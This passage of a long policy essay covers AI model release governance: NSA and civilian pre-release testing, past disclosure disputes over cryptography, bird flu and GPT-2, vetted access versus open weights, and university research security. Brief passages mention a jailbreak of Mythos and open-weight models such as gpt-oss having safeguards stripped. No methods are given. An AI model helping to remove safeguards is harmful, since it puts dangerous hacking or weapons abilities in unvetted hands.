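Supporters of a role for the NSA point to its skill and its access to secrets. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. The NSA also wants to use frontier models itself, which gives it a reason other than protecting the public to be interested in their hacking ability.

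The nuclear classifier suggests that security and civilian agencies could share the work. The NNSA's experts tested Claude in secret and then wrote material that people without access to its secrets could use. NSA hackers could test a model and pass a graded result to a civilian office, which would deal with the company and explain the decision. CAISI's agreements already allow classified tests and evaluators from other agencies. But Trahan's argument depends on a civilian agency being open, and CAISI has stopped publishing even though it is still in the Commerce Department. Congress would have to require publication wherever it put the testers.

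### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

Trump's order ruled out licensing, but only under that section, and it did not affect the powers that departments already had by law. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

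Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing the model on 9 July, and later that month Google said it had given officials early access to one of its models. The law did not require either company to cooperate, but both had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market.

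Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins to "harden into de facto standards of care", even without threats. A customer or a court may then ask why a company stayed out. Davis Wright Tremaine wonders whether officials will use the review to extract concessions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, thinks the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy, and calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

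Other critics say the scheme is too weak. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short. Roll Call (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants the Energy Department to run compulsory reviews under a bill he introduced in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat.

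MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another bill, which Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models and information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with hacking or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

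The bill would give the NSA much more power than it has now, and reviews of up to 60 days would delay some releases. But a company would know what it had to hand over and when the review would end.

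## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

Once testers have measured what a model can do, someone has to decide who may have it. Scientists have long faced the same decision about papers and inventions, and American officials have tried to influence it since at least the 1970s, through both legal orders and polite requests. In three well-documented episodes, the people who wanted secrecy settled for less than they first asked for.

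### The NSA and the cryptographers

Governments did most of the work in cryptography, the study of codes, until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish encryption schemes that were very hard to break. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt these schemes, or learn from them how weak their own codes were. It also feared for American codes, because encryption machines stay in use for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030.

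*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces the dispute to 1977, when a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warned the institute that papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The institute went ahead with the symposium, though professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to ensure their universities' legal backing.

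The next interventions were official orders under a 1951 law that lets the government forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described the device to anyone but federal agents. It gave no reason or end date and didn't mention any way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. According to a U.S. congressional report on invention secrecy, no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was appropriate.

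The NSA was divided about the scrambler. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history in which two of the agency's directorates opposed classifying it. One official, Howard Rosenblum, noted that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The Army's reviewer had also advised against secrecy, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The inventors knew none of this. They took their story to a reporter at *Science*, which ran it in September 1978. The government lifted the secrecy order in October, having already withdrawn Davida's in June after protests.

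In 1980 the NSA tried to influence research before it began. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF) about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher. He warned that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they seek NSA funding instead. The NSF funded both. It required Adleman to report any result that might need classifying and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to those terms and negotiated different ones. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

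A nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel worked out a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed instead that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member panel, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a minority report against any restraint because he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

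By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how those two cases were resolved. But because the journal and the NSA received each paper at the same time, the agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a breakthrough, might reach the public before NSA reviewers could react.

The scheme had unusual advantages. A few dozen researchers then worked on cryptography, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and had experts who could understand every paper. No agency could read all the AI research published today, and nobody in government is as far ahead of the leading AI companies as the NSA was ahead of the universities in 1975.

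### A rule for universities

By the early 1980s officials worried more broadly that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American campuses. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that a good deal of technology had leaked, but that universities and open publication had contributed little. The panel also thought that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken the United States, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

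President Reagan largely adopted this view in September 1985 in a directive, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189). He defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The products of this research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. The funding agency had to consider whether to classify the work before making a grant and review the grant periodically afterwards.

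Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, written soon afterwards, warned of a loophole in its wording and in the memorandum circulated with it. The loophole is most likely the final clause, which rules out other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export control laws are statutes, so officials could still use them to restrict unclassified research. But according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, the export rules came to include a similar exemption for research that scientists intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on.

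The directive is still in force, but it is little help to AI companies because Reagan excluded proprietary research and product development from its definition of fundamental research. It protects a professor with a federal grant who publishes a method for finding software flaws, unless an agency classifies the work or a statute applies, but it doesn't protect a company that trains a model to find the same flaws. Reagan's officials were thinking of laboratories that published and companies that kept secrets, and didn't provide for companies that give their products away.

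### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed many of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Both teams had produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the papers were safe to publish. The board thought the world needed to know the main finding, since nobody had been sure that the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. But it feared that someone could use the details to make such a virus, so that autumn it recommended leaving them out. Only vetted experts would receive the full methods.

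In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and both research teams revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some corrections. The majority explained in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the mutations Fouchier's paper described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. They thought the data might help officials watch for threatening strains, and that American censorship would damage international cooperation against flu. The six dissenters concluded that the paper did describe such a virus, and they doubted that flu monitoring was good enough to use the data.

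One of the board's members, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, thought the process had determined the result. In a leaked letter, reported in Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, he complained that most of the experts invited to speak did similar research and had an interest in the outcome. He called the classified security briefing one of the most useless he had ever attended. Officials had also decided that releasing the details only to vetted experts was too difficult, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many members still preferred their original plan. Both the majority and the minority called for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them.

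The board could only advise. After the vote, *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, said the journal intended to publish Kawaoka's paper as soon as possible, subject to any legal issues, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June. That same month, the blog emptywheel (2012) called the board's fears "entirely unfounded", though nobody could have known that so soon.

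### When publishing helps the attacker

The cryptographers and the virologists both argued about whether disclosure helps people who would cause harm more than those who would prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine the answer.

A publication helps an attacker only if he would not have discovered the same thing himself or learned it from other attackers. He must also be able to use it, which may take money and skills that the paper does not supply. The attackers who gain most are therefore those able to apply the result but not to discover it. In a publication, a new idea is most useful to experts, while finished code helps people who could not write it and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

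Publication helps defenders if they did not already know of the danger, and if an effective remedy exists and can reach the people at risk cheaply. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with locks. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send out the update over the internet. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, since the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

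A simple calculation combines the main factors. Suppose that a flaw would cause harm *H* if attackers knew of it and nobody had fixed it. If the finder keeps quiet, attackers discover it anyway with chance *q*, so the expected harm is *qH*. If the finder publishes, attackers certainly know, but defenders fix a share *d* of the affected systems, which leaves (1 − *d*)*H*. Publishing lowers the expected harm when 1 − *d* is less than *q*. The figures in this table are invented for illustration:

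| Invented example | *q* | *d* | Harm if secret | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6*H* | 0.3*H* |
| Biological method | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2*H* | 0.9*H* |

Publishing halves the expected harm from the software flaw but multiplies the expected harm from the biological method by 4.5. Publishing the biological method would reduce expected harm only if defences covered more than 80% of the danger.

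The calculation leaves out private warnings. If the finder tells only the software's maker, and half of the users are safe before attackers find the flaw, the harm from not publishing falls from 0.6*H* to 0.3*H*, the same as the harm from publishing. In biology, there may be no equivalent of the software's maker to warn.

It also assumes that any attacker who reads the paper can use it. If the chance of that in the biological example were only 0.2, the harm after publication would be 0.2 × 0.9*H*, or 0.18*H*, slightly less than with secrecy. Scientists' dispute about tacit knowledge therefore matters to editors. An AI model that helps novices follow technical instructions could raise that chance, making papers published years ago more dangerous.

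Timing is also missing, and it matters because attackers can read a paper on the day it appears, while repairs come later. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately set aside the benefits of science other than security, which may outweigh a modest danger. The people who estimate *q* and *d* often have a stake in the answer. A researcher who wants to publish can always argue that *q* is close to 1 because a competitor will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count the competitor's paper, because every researcher could make the same excuse. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

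"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge", a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fakes gives only limited protection, because attackers can train their systems to evade it.

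Since 2020, AI has also weakened the case for disclosure in software, which was their example of a field where it works. Models that find flaws raise *q*, because attackers can run them too, which favours publishing. But they also flood maintainers with reports, which lowers *d*. In its review, VulnCheck counted only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger as fixed. With *d* at 0.04, publishing would do more good than harm only if attackers had more than a 96% chance of finding the flaw without help. Publication might lead some maintainers to fix flaws faster, so the true threshold is probably lower.

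### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first prominent attempt by an AI developer to adopt practices from computer security. The company called the plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before making it public. In February it published a paper and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to weigh the risks and benefits of each size.

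Two master's students at Brown University did not wait for OpenAI. They built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could do the same and that holding back the original was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws typically delay publication for about a month, while OpenAI was taking many months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that an independent researcher also announced a replica and planned to release it in open defiance of the company. Shevlane and Dafoe did not think such replicas proved that holding back was futile, because many people who might misuse a text generator are less skilled than a graduate student in computer science.

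When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. A centre for the study of extremism had shown that someone could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI also published a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone.

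Later experience suggests that OpenAI's early risk assessments focused on the wrong kinds of misuse. After it began selling access to GPT-3 and to a programming model, OpenAI reported that the misuse it saw included spam for dubious medical products and racist role play. Neither had featured in those assessments as prominently as political influence operations.

The absence of misuse in 2019 does not prove that the delay was pointless, since the full model was not available to misuse. A stronger criticism is that the delay gave defenders little to do. A software company that learns of a flaw can use the month before publication to fix it, but there was no similar fix for the public's willingness to believe fluent text. The release of Claude Mythos was closer to the way security flaws are disclosed, because only selected organisations had the model for about eight weeks and they could use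 that time to fix the flaws it found. The Decoder compared the two cases and noted that this time the developer had thousands of flaws as evidence of the danger.

### Access for vetted users

An AI company can fairly easily provide the selective access that NSABB wanted in 2012 and officials considered unworkable. Anyone who receives a scientific method can pass it on, but a closed model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can choose its customers, record what they do, and cut them off.

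Companies used several versions of this arrangement in 2026. For Mythos, Anthropic chose the organisations itself, roughly 50 of them according to Schneier's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), and later vetted security professionals individually. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer at first, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

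Sceptics doubt that such restrictions reflect real danger. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that two months after calling the model too dangerous to release, Anthropic had added some safeguards and was selling it to anyone who could pay. The timing was good for its business. But Anthropic had said from the beginning that it wanted to give defenders a head start, which could only be temporary. It is fairer to ask whether the safeguards were good enough by then. A jailbreak led the government to intervene in June, which suggests that officials thought they were not.

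Restricting access can hurt honest users, who may lose a model overnight. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music start-up, told Dawn that the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June made him realise how much he depended on it, "almost like a drug", and led him to consider open models, which nobody can switch off. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period preceded the government's order, so lower prices probably explain more of the fall than fear of another withdrawal.

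### The case for open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse or remove users. The most popular open-weight models now come from China. Within a day of its release in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking of programming ability, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The Trump administration, which was about to accuse Moonshot of distillation, considered restricting Chinese open models. American technology companies feared that the restrictions might be extended to all open models.

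On 24 July a group of companies led by Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI.

The signatories first argue that many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, while a closed model may be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter compares open models with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and which the American military uses.

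Supporters of openness also argue that it helps defence. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Developers could also supply these models through vetted access, but only to defenders they know of and trust. Pierre Stock, of the French developer Mistral, told CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that companies in regulated industries such as finance want open models partly to build cyber defences suited to their own systems.

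The third argument is about power. The signatories think that relying on a few closed models would leave an essential technology in a few companies' hands and create a few points of failure. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that government is also a danger, since officials who can pressure a handful of suppliers can interfere with what people may use. The events of June showed that this can happen.

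The letter's signatories concede the main objection, that developers cannot control weights once they have released them and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition would still be the wrong remedy.

Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in saying so. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, and Microsoft sells access to both open and closed models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the day before the letter appeared that the company believed in access, but he did not directly oppose a ban.

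### The case for restraint

Anthropic did not sign. Axios called it the most prominent holdout in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good".

He worries about models that do have dangerous abilities. The developer of an open model can't monitor how people use it, can do little to stop people removing its safeguards, and can't withdraw it. He disputes the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while a vaccine programme takes years even when it goes well. He thinks *d* in the earlier calculation would stay close to zero for a long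 time. The signatories' best example is software, where *d* has historically been high, so each side may be right about the field it has in mind.

Amodei also thinks that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States, a danger that does not depend on whether the weights are public. He prefers stricter control of chip sales and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would hold back the companies that make free competing models. Anthropic would still gain if fewer people used those models.

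The difficulty of keeping safeguards on an open model is well documented. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes the case of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had delayed the release and deliberately trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, to learn how dangerous an altered version could be. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards stripped out have since appeared. They show that OpenAI had to judge the model by what it could do without safeguards, though not that its judgement was wrong, since it had expected people to alter the model.

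Developers are looking for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Some try to make a model forget selected subjects, or to build it so that later training cannot restore that knowledge. Critics have found that such methods either damage useful abilities or can be bypassed. Amodei mentions newer work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training a model in separable modules. If one of these methods proves reliable, a developer could publish a model without its most dangerous parts, and much of the dispute would disappear.

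For now, open models probably pose a greater practical danger in hacking than in biology, and that danger is growing. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading Western models on hacking benchmarks in July, according to The Decoder. But CNN reports that experts consider open models only months behind closed ones in general. If the gap in hacking also shrinks to months, limiting a future model like Mythos to vetted users will protect the public only until an open model catches up.

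### Who decides

The people with the last word have differed from one arrangement to the next, and so has their ability to correct a mistake:

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | If the decision proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order on a patent (1978) | The defence agency that wants it | The agency can lift the order |
| NSA's review of cryptography papers (from 1981) | The author | Nobody can recall a published paper |
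| NSDD-189 (since 1985) | The funding agency, by classifying the research | The agency can declassify it, but can't recall what is already public |
| Bird-flu papers (2012) | The journals and authors, after official advice | Nobody can recall a published paper |
| GPT-2's staged release (2019) | OpenAI | OpenAI could stop before the next stage |
| Vetted access (2026) | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | The developer can close accounts |
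| Open weights | The developer, once | Nobody can recall the copies |

Developers of open models have the most freedom and the least chance to correct an error. Özcan and colleagues note that no shared standard guides them. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without publishing comparable tests, so outsiders could not tell whether they had run any. In the United States, the federal review of new models also excludes open ones.

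Özcan and colleagues want standards that set clear thresholds for open release. Amodei would go further and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting weaker models from start-ups and universities. That would move part of the decision to release a model from the developer to whoever runs the test. It would be fairer than a rule aimed only at open models, but much would depend on who sets the threshold. A company whose models are already expensive to test could also bear the cost more easily than a small rival.

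*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, instead proposes protecting AI companies from competition law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The proposal would give American developers a reason to release models that customers might prefer to Chinese ones. The institute admits that few models may be suitable, since each would have to be good enough to compete and safe enough to publish. The scheme would also reward companies for releasing models on dates fixed in advance, which could put pressure on the evaluators.

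No American rule binds Moonshot or DeepSeek. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because an outbreak would threaten it too. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, but also warned about how fast the technology is progressing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models as capable as Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either.

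## Security services and universities

When OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room, its staff could trace the culprit, cut his access and call the FBI. A university president who learns that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a machine-learning group has fewer options. The professor who runs the group chose its topics, students and collaborators, and may have tenure. One office sees the grants, another handles visas, and the department may manage its own computers. They may all be unaware that a doctoral student is writing a paper with a former classmate in Beijing, because sharing a draft requires no contract.

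Universities also publish most of what they discover and recruit students worldwide. Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) argues that British universities thrive on this openness, but that it also leaves their knowledge vulnerable to theft or misuse by foreign states. American policy has favoured openness in basic research since Reagan's 1985 directive. Few universities employ anyone to look for spies, and their staff may not want to help. FBI officials told Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that universities may not want to be seen as "turning over" their students (*National Security*, October 2026).

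### The FBI's board of university presidents

In December 2005 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, appointed about 20 university presidents and chancellors to a National Security Higher Education Advisory Board, which met roughly three times a year. By 2007, Inside Higher Ed reported, its members had discussed cyberattacks, the shootings at Virginia Tech, and how to protect faculty research. Most of that research was "wide open", unlike classified work, for which everyone knew the rules.

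The board had no power over research, but it let university presidents hear the FBI's concerns and gave the FBI some idea of how a campus works. COGR (2018), an association of research universities, valued the board as a place for candid discussion. It also praised the FBI's separate contacts on individual campuses, which gave each side someone to call about threats such as data breaches.

The FBI suspended the board in a letter dated 21 February 2018. Nearly a month later, bureau officials briefed congressional staff on foreign threats to American research and said they did not know whether the board still existed, according to the House Science Committee. After the universities complained, the FBI appointed an academic liaison in its Office of Private Sector who could reach any division of the bureau. When historically Black colleges received bomb threats in 2022, the liaison put them on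 one call with the relevant investigators.

In 2023 the bureau moved the liaison to its Counterintelligence Division. Four university associations protested in a letter published by the Association of American Universities. They had good relations with the division but also needed to talk to the FBI about computer break-ins, terrorism and dangerous microbes, and were already struggling to arrange a briefing on antisemitic threats. A professor may also take a call from a general liaison office as an offer of help but a call from counterintelligence as the start of an investigation, a difficulty the associations did not raise.

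The FBI still has an academic coordinator in each field office, but the GAO found that relationships with universities vary and recommended a plan to strengthen them. Bureaucracy Times' *Universities Warned FBI Its Academic Outreach Reorganization Was Undermining Security* (2026) reports that the bureau agreed. The bureau may lack the people to carry out the plan, however. In NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026), five sources said that many field offices had filled only 50 to 60% of their counterintelligence posts because managers had moved agents to immigration and violent crime. An FBI spokesperson called this false and said that the bureau's counterintelligence task forces had grown to more than 1,500 people, including staff from other agencies.

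Contact of this kind is voluntary for an AI laboratory. The coordinator offers a briefing and hopes for a call if someone notices, for example, a visitor copying files unrelated to his project. The same field office can open an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry that requires no evidence of a crime. The GAO counted around 50 assessments that concerned a professor's or administrator's work at an American university, according to Nextgov's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026).

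### Rules with money attached

The American government has more leverage when it pays for the research. In January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which requires scientists who seek federal grants to disclose their foreign appointments and sources of support, and large research institutions to certify that they run a research security programme.

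OSTP (2024), the White House science office, set out in July 2024 what a research security programme must contain. The rules apply to universities and similar institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. The University of Oklahoma's summary for its staff lists four required elements, which are cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and export control training. The White House wanted universities to see themselves as "the first line of defense", according to the Computing Research Association's *OSTP Releases Research Security Memo to Research Agencies; Begins Implementation Timeline* (2024).

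A professor of machine learning at a large university would therefore have to declare a visiting post in Shenzhen, take a training course and perhaps register a conference trip. She would also learn when explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student counts as an export. The four elements do not stop her from publishing her results or hiring the student. The rules do not cover most commercial AI developers, although their models are worth far more to a thief than most university work.

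The programme has taken effect slowly. According to COGR, the cybersecurity standards and a training module on foreign travel were still pending at the end of September 2025, and the National Institutes of Health had just withdrawn one of its notices. Each funding agency issues its own policy and gives universities 18 months from then to certify compliance, so a university with five federal funders may face five deadlines. JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* warns that a university could be liable for fraud against the government if its certification is wrong.

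An older law, section 117 of the Higher Education Act, requires universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year from one source. The Trump administration has enforced it more strictly, and in February 2026 the State Department began helping with investigations. On 1 October the AAU sued the Education Department for deciding to publish donors' names after promising universities it would not. A judge temporarily blocked the publication of names that were not yet public, according to National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities* (2026). The order did not excuse anyone from reporting, but universities that believe the government broke a promise about donors will be more cautious about volunteering information about their researchers.

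### Britain's public alert

For years, Britain relied on advice. MI5's advisory arm, now the NPSA, published its Trusted Research guidance in 2019. It encourages researchers to find out who their partners are, what those partners might do with the results, and where the money comes from. Since March 2022, academics have also been able to take specific cases to a government office, the Research Collaboration Advice Team. The Research Collaboration Advice Team (2026) describes its purpose as giving trusted advice on national security concerns, particularly where regulations apply to a partnership. A university AI group could, for example, ask the team about a Chinese institute's offer of joint funding before signing.

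The heads of MI5 and the National Cyber Security Centre have also briefed university leaders in person. The first briefing, in April 2024, was for 24 universities (Ward, 2024), and more than 70 sent people to the second, in February 2026. The government then announced a £3 million package that includes a new route for senior university staff to report foreign interference directly to officials, including the security services, according to the Department for Education's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference* (2026). This partly solves the problem of whom to contact, but only for senior staff.

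On 30 September 2026, MI5 took the new step of publishing an "espionage alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), which it accused of funding academic work that improves the spying abilities of China's Ministry of State Security. The subjects included AI, cybersecurity and steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside other data. MI5 had identified more than 100 UK-based academics who had contributed to the institute's projects. It said many would have done so in good faith, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*. Some headlines omitted that qualification. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reported that China rejected the accusation.

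The publicity changed the academics' legal position. The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence for people to materially assist a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know that their conduct will do so. Before the alert, a computer scientist could say that nobody outside government knew what the institute was. David Kernohan points out in Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) that anyone doing research with the institute's support can now be expected to know. A security service can create a risk of prosecution by publishing a warning, without asking Parliament for a new rule or proving anything in court. The advice in this case concerned only one named funder.

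Even so, the advice is hard to follow. A British researcher may have an agreement with a Chinese university and no way to see who ultimately pays for the Chinese half of the project. Kernohan notes that Britain has no national database of international collaborations. He also thinks the usual method, speaking privately with senior managers, must no longer work well enough. According to Wired-Gov's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, had complained the previous December that official warnings went unheeded without powerful examples. The CGTRI alert provided such an example.

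Universities complain that the government leaves them with the costs and the doubtful cases. RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* (2026) calls the guidance ambiguous and argues that the government should compensate them. Slow advice is also a problem, because an answer that arrives after a funding deadline is in effect a refusal. In November, a parliamentary committee concluded that the system was so slow that cautious universities gave up potentially valuable collaborations, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026).

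### Canada's restricted permission

Bill C-70, which became law in June 2024, loosened the limits on CSIS, Canada's intelligence service, so that it can share information outside the federal government to build resilience against threats. A former CSIS officer with 32 years' service told parliamentarians that this would considerably widen disclosure, including to universities doing sensitive research (testimony on openparliament.ca).

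Without further authorisation, CSIS cannot pass on personal information about Canadians, permanent residents or anyone else in Canada, or name Canadian organisations, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025). An amendment made an exception for the organisation receiving the warning. Its sponsor gave the example of telling a company that a foreign state wants its proprietary technology (openparliament.ca).

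CSIS can now tell an AI laboratory that a certain foreign institute is seeking its work on training methods. It cannot simply add that one of the laboratory's postdocs is sending files home, even though the laboratory could act fastest on that information. The restriction is reasonable because the postdoc would have no chance to respond to the accusation.

CSIS imposes no requirements on universities, but Canada's research funders do. Since May 2024, they have refused grants in listed sensitive fields, including AI, to projects whose researchers are affiliated with any of about 100 named institutions in China, Iran and Russia. Researchers can check the list in advance. The Martlet's *New legislation may affect international research* reported that universities were more worried about another part of Bill C-70, a register of people who act for foreign states, which many feared could harm international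 research.

| Channel | What it asks of a university AI laboratory | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI field-office contacts | Accept briefings and report suspicions | Voluntary; the FBI has agreed to plan improvements |
| NSPM-33 | Declare foreign posts and funding; train staff; secure travel and networks | Compulsory for large recipients of federal money, on staggered dates |
| Trusted Research and the UK advice team | Check partners and their funders, and ask when in doubt | Advisory |
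| MI5's alert on CGTRI | End any work the institute funds | In force, with a risk of prosecution |
| CSIS disclosures | Protect itself after a warning | Voluntary, under the 2024 law |

### Why the agencies worry

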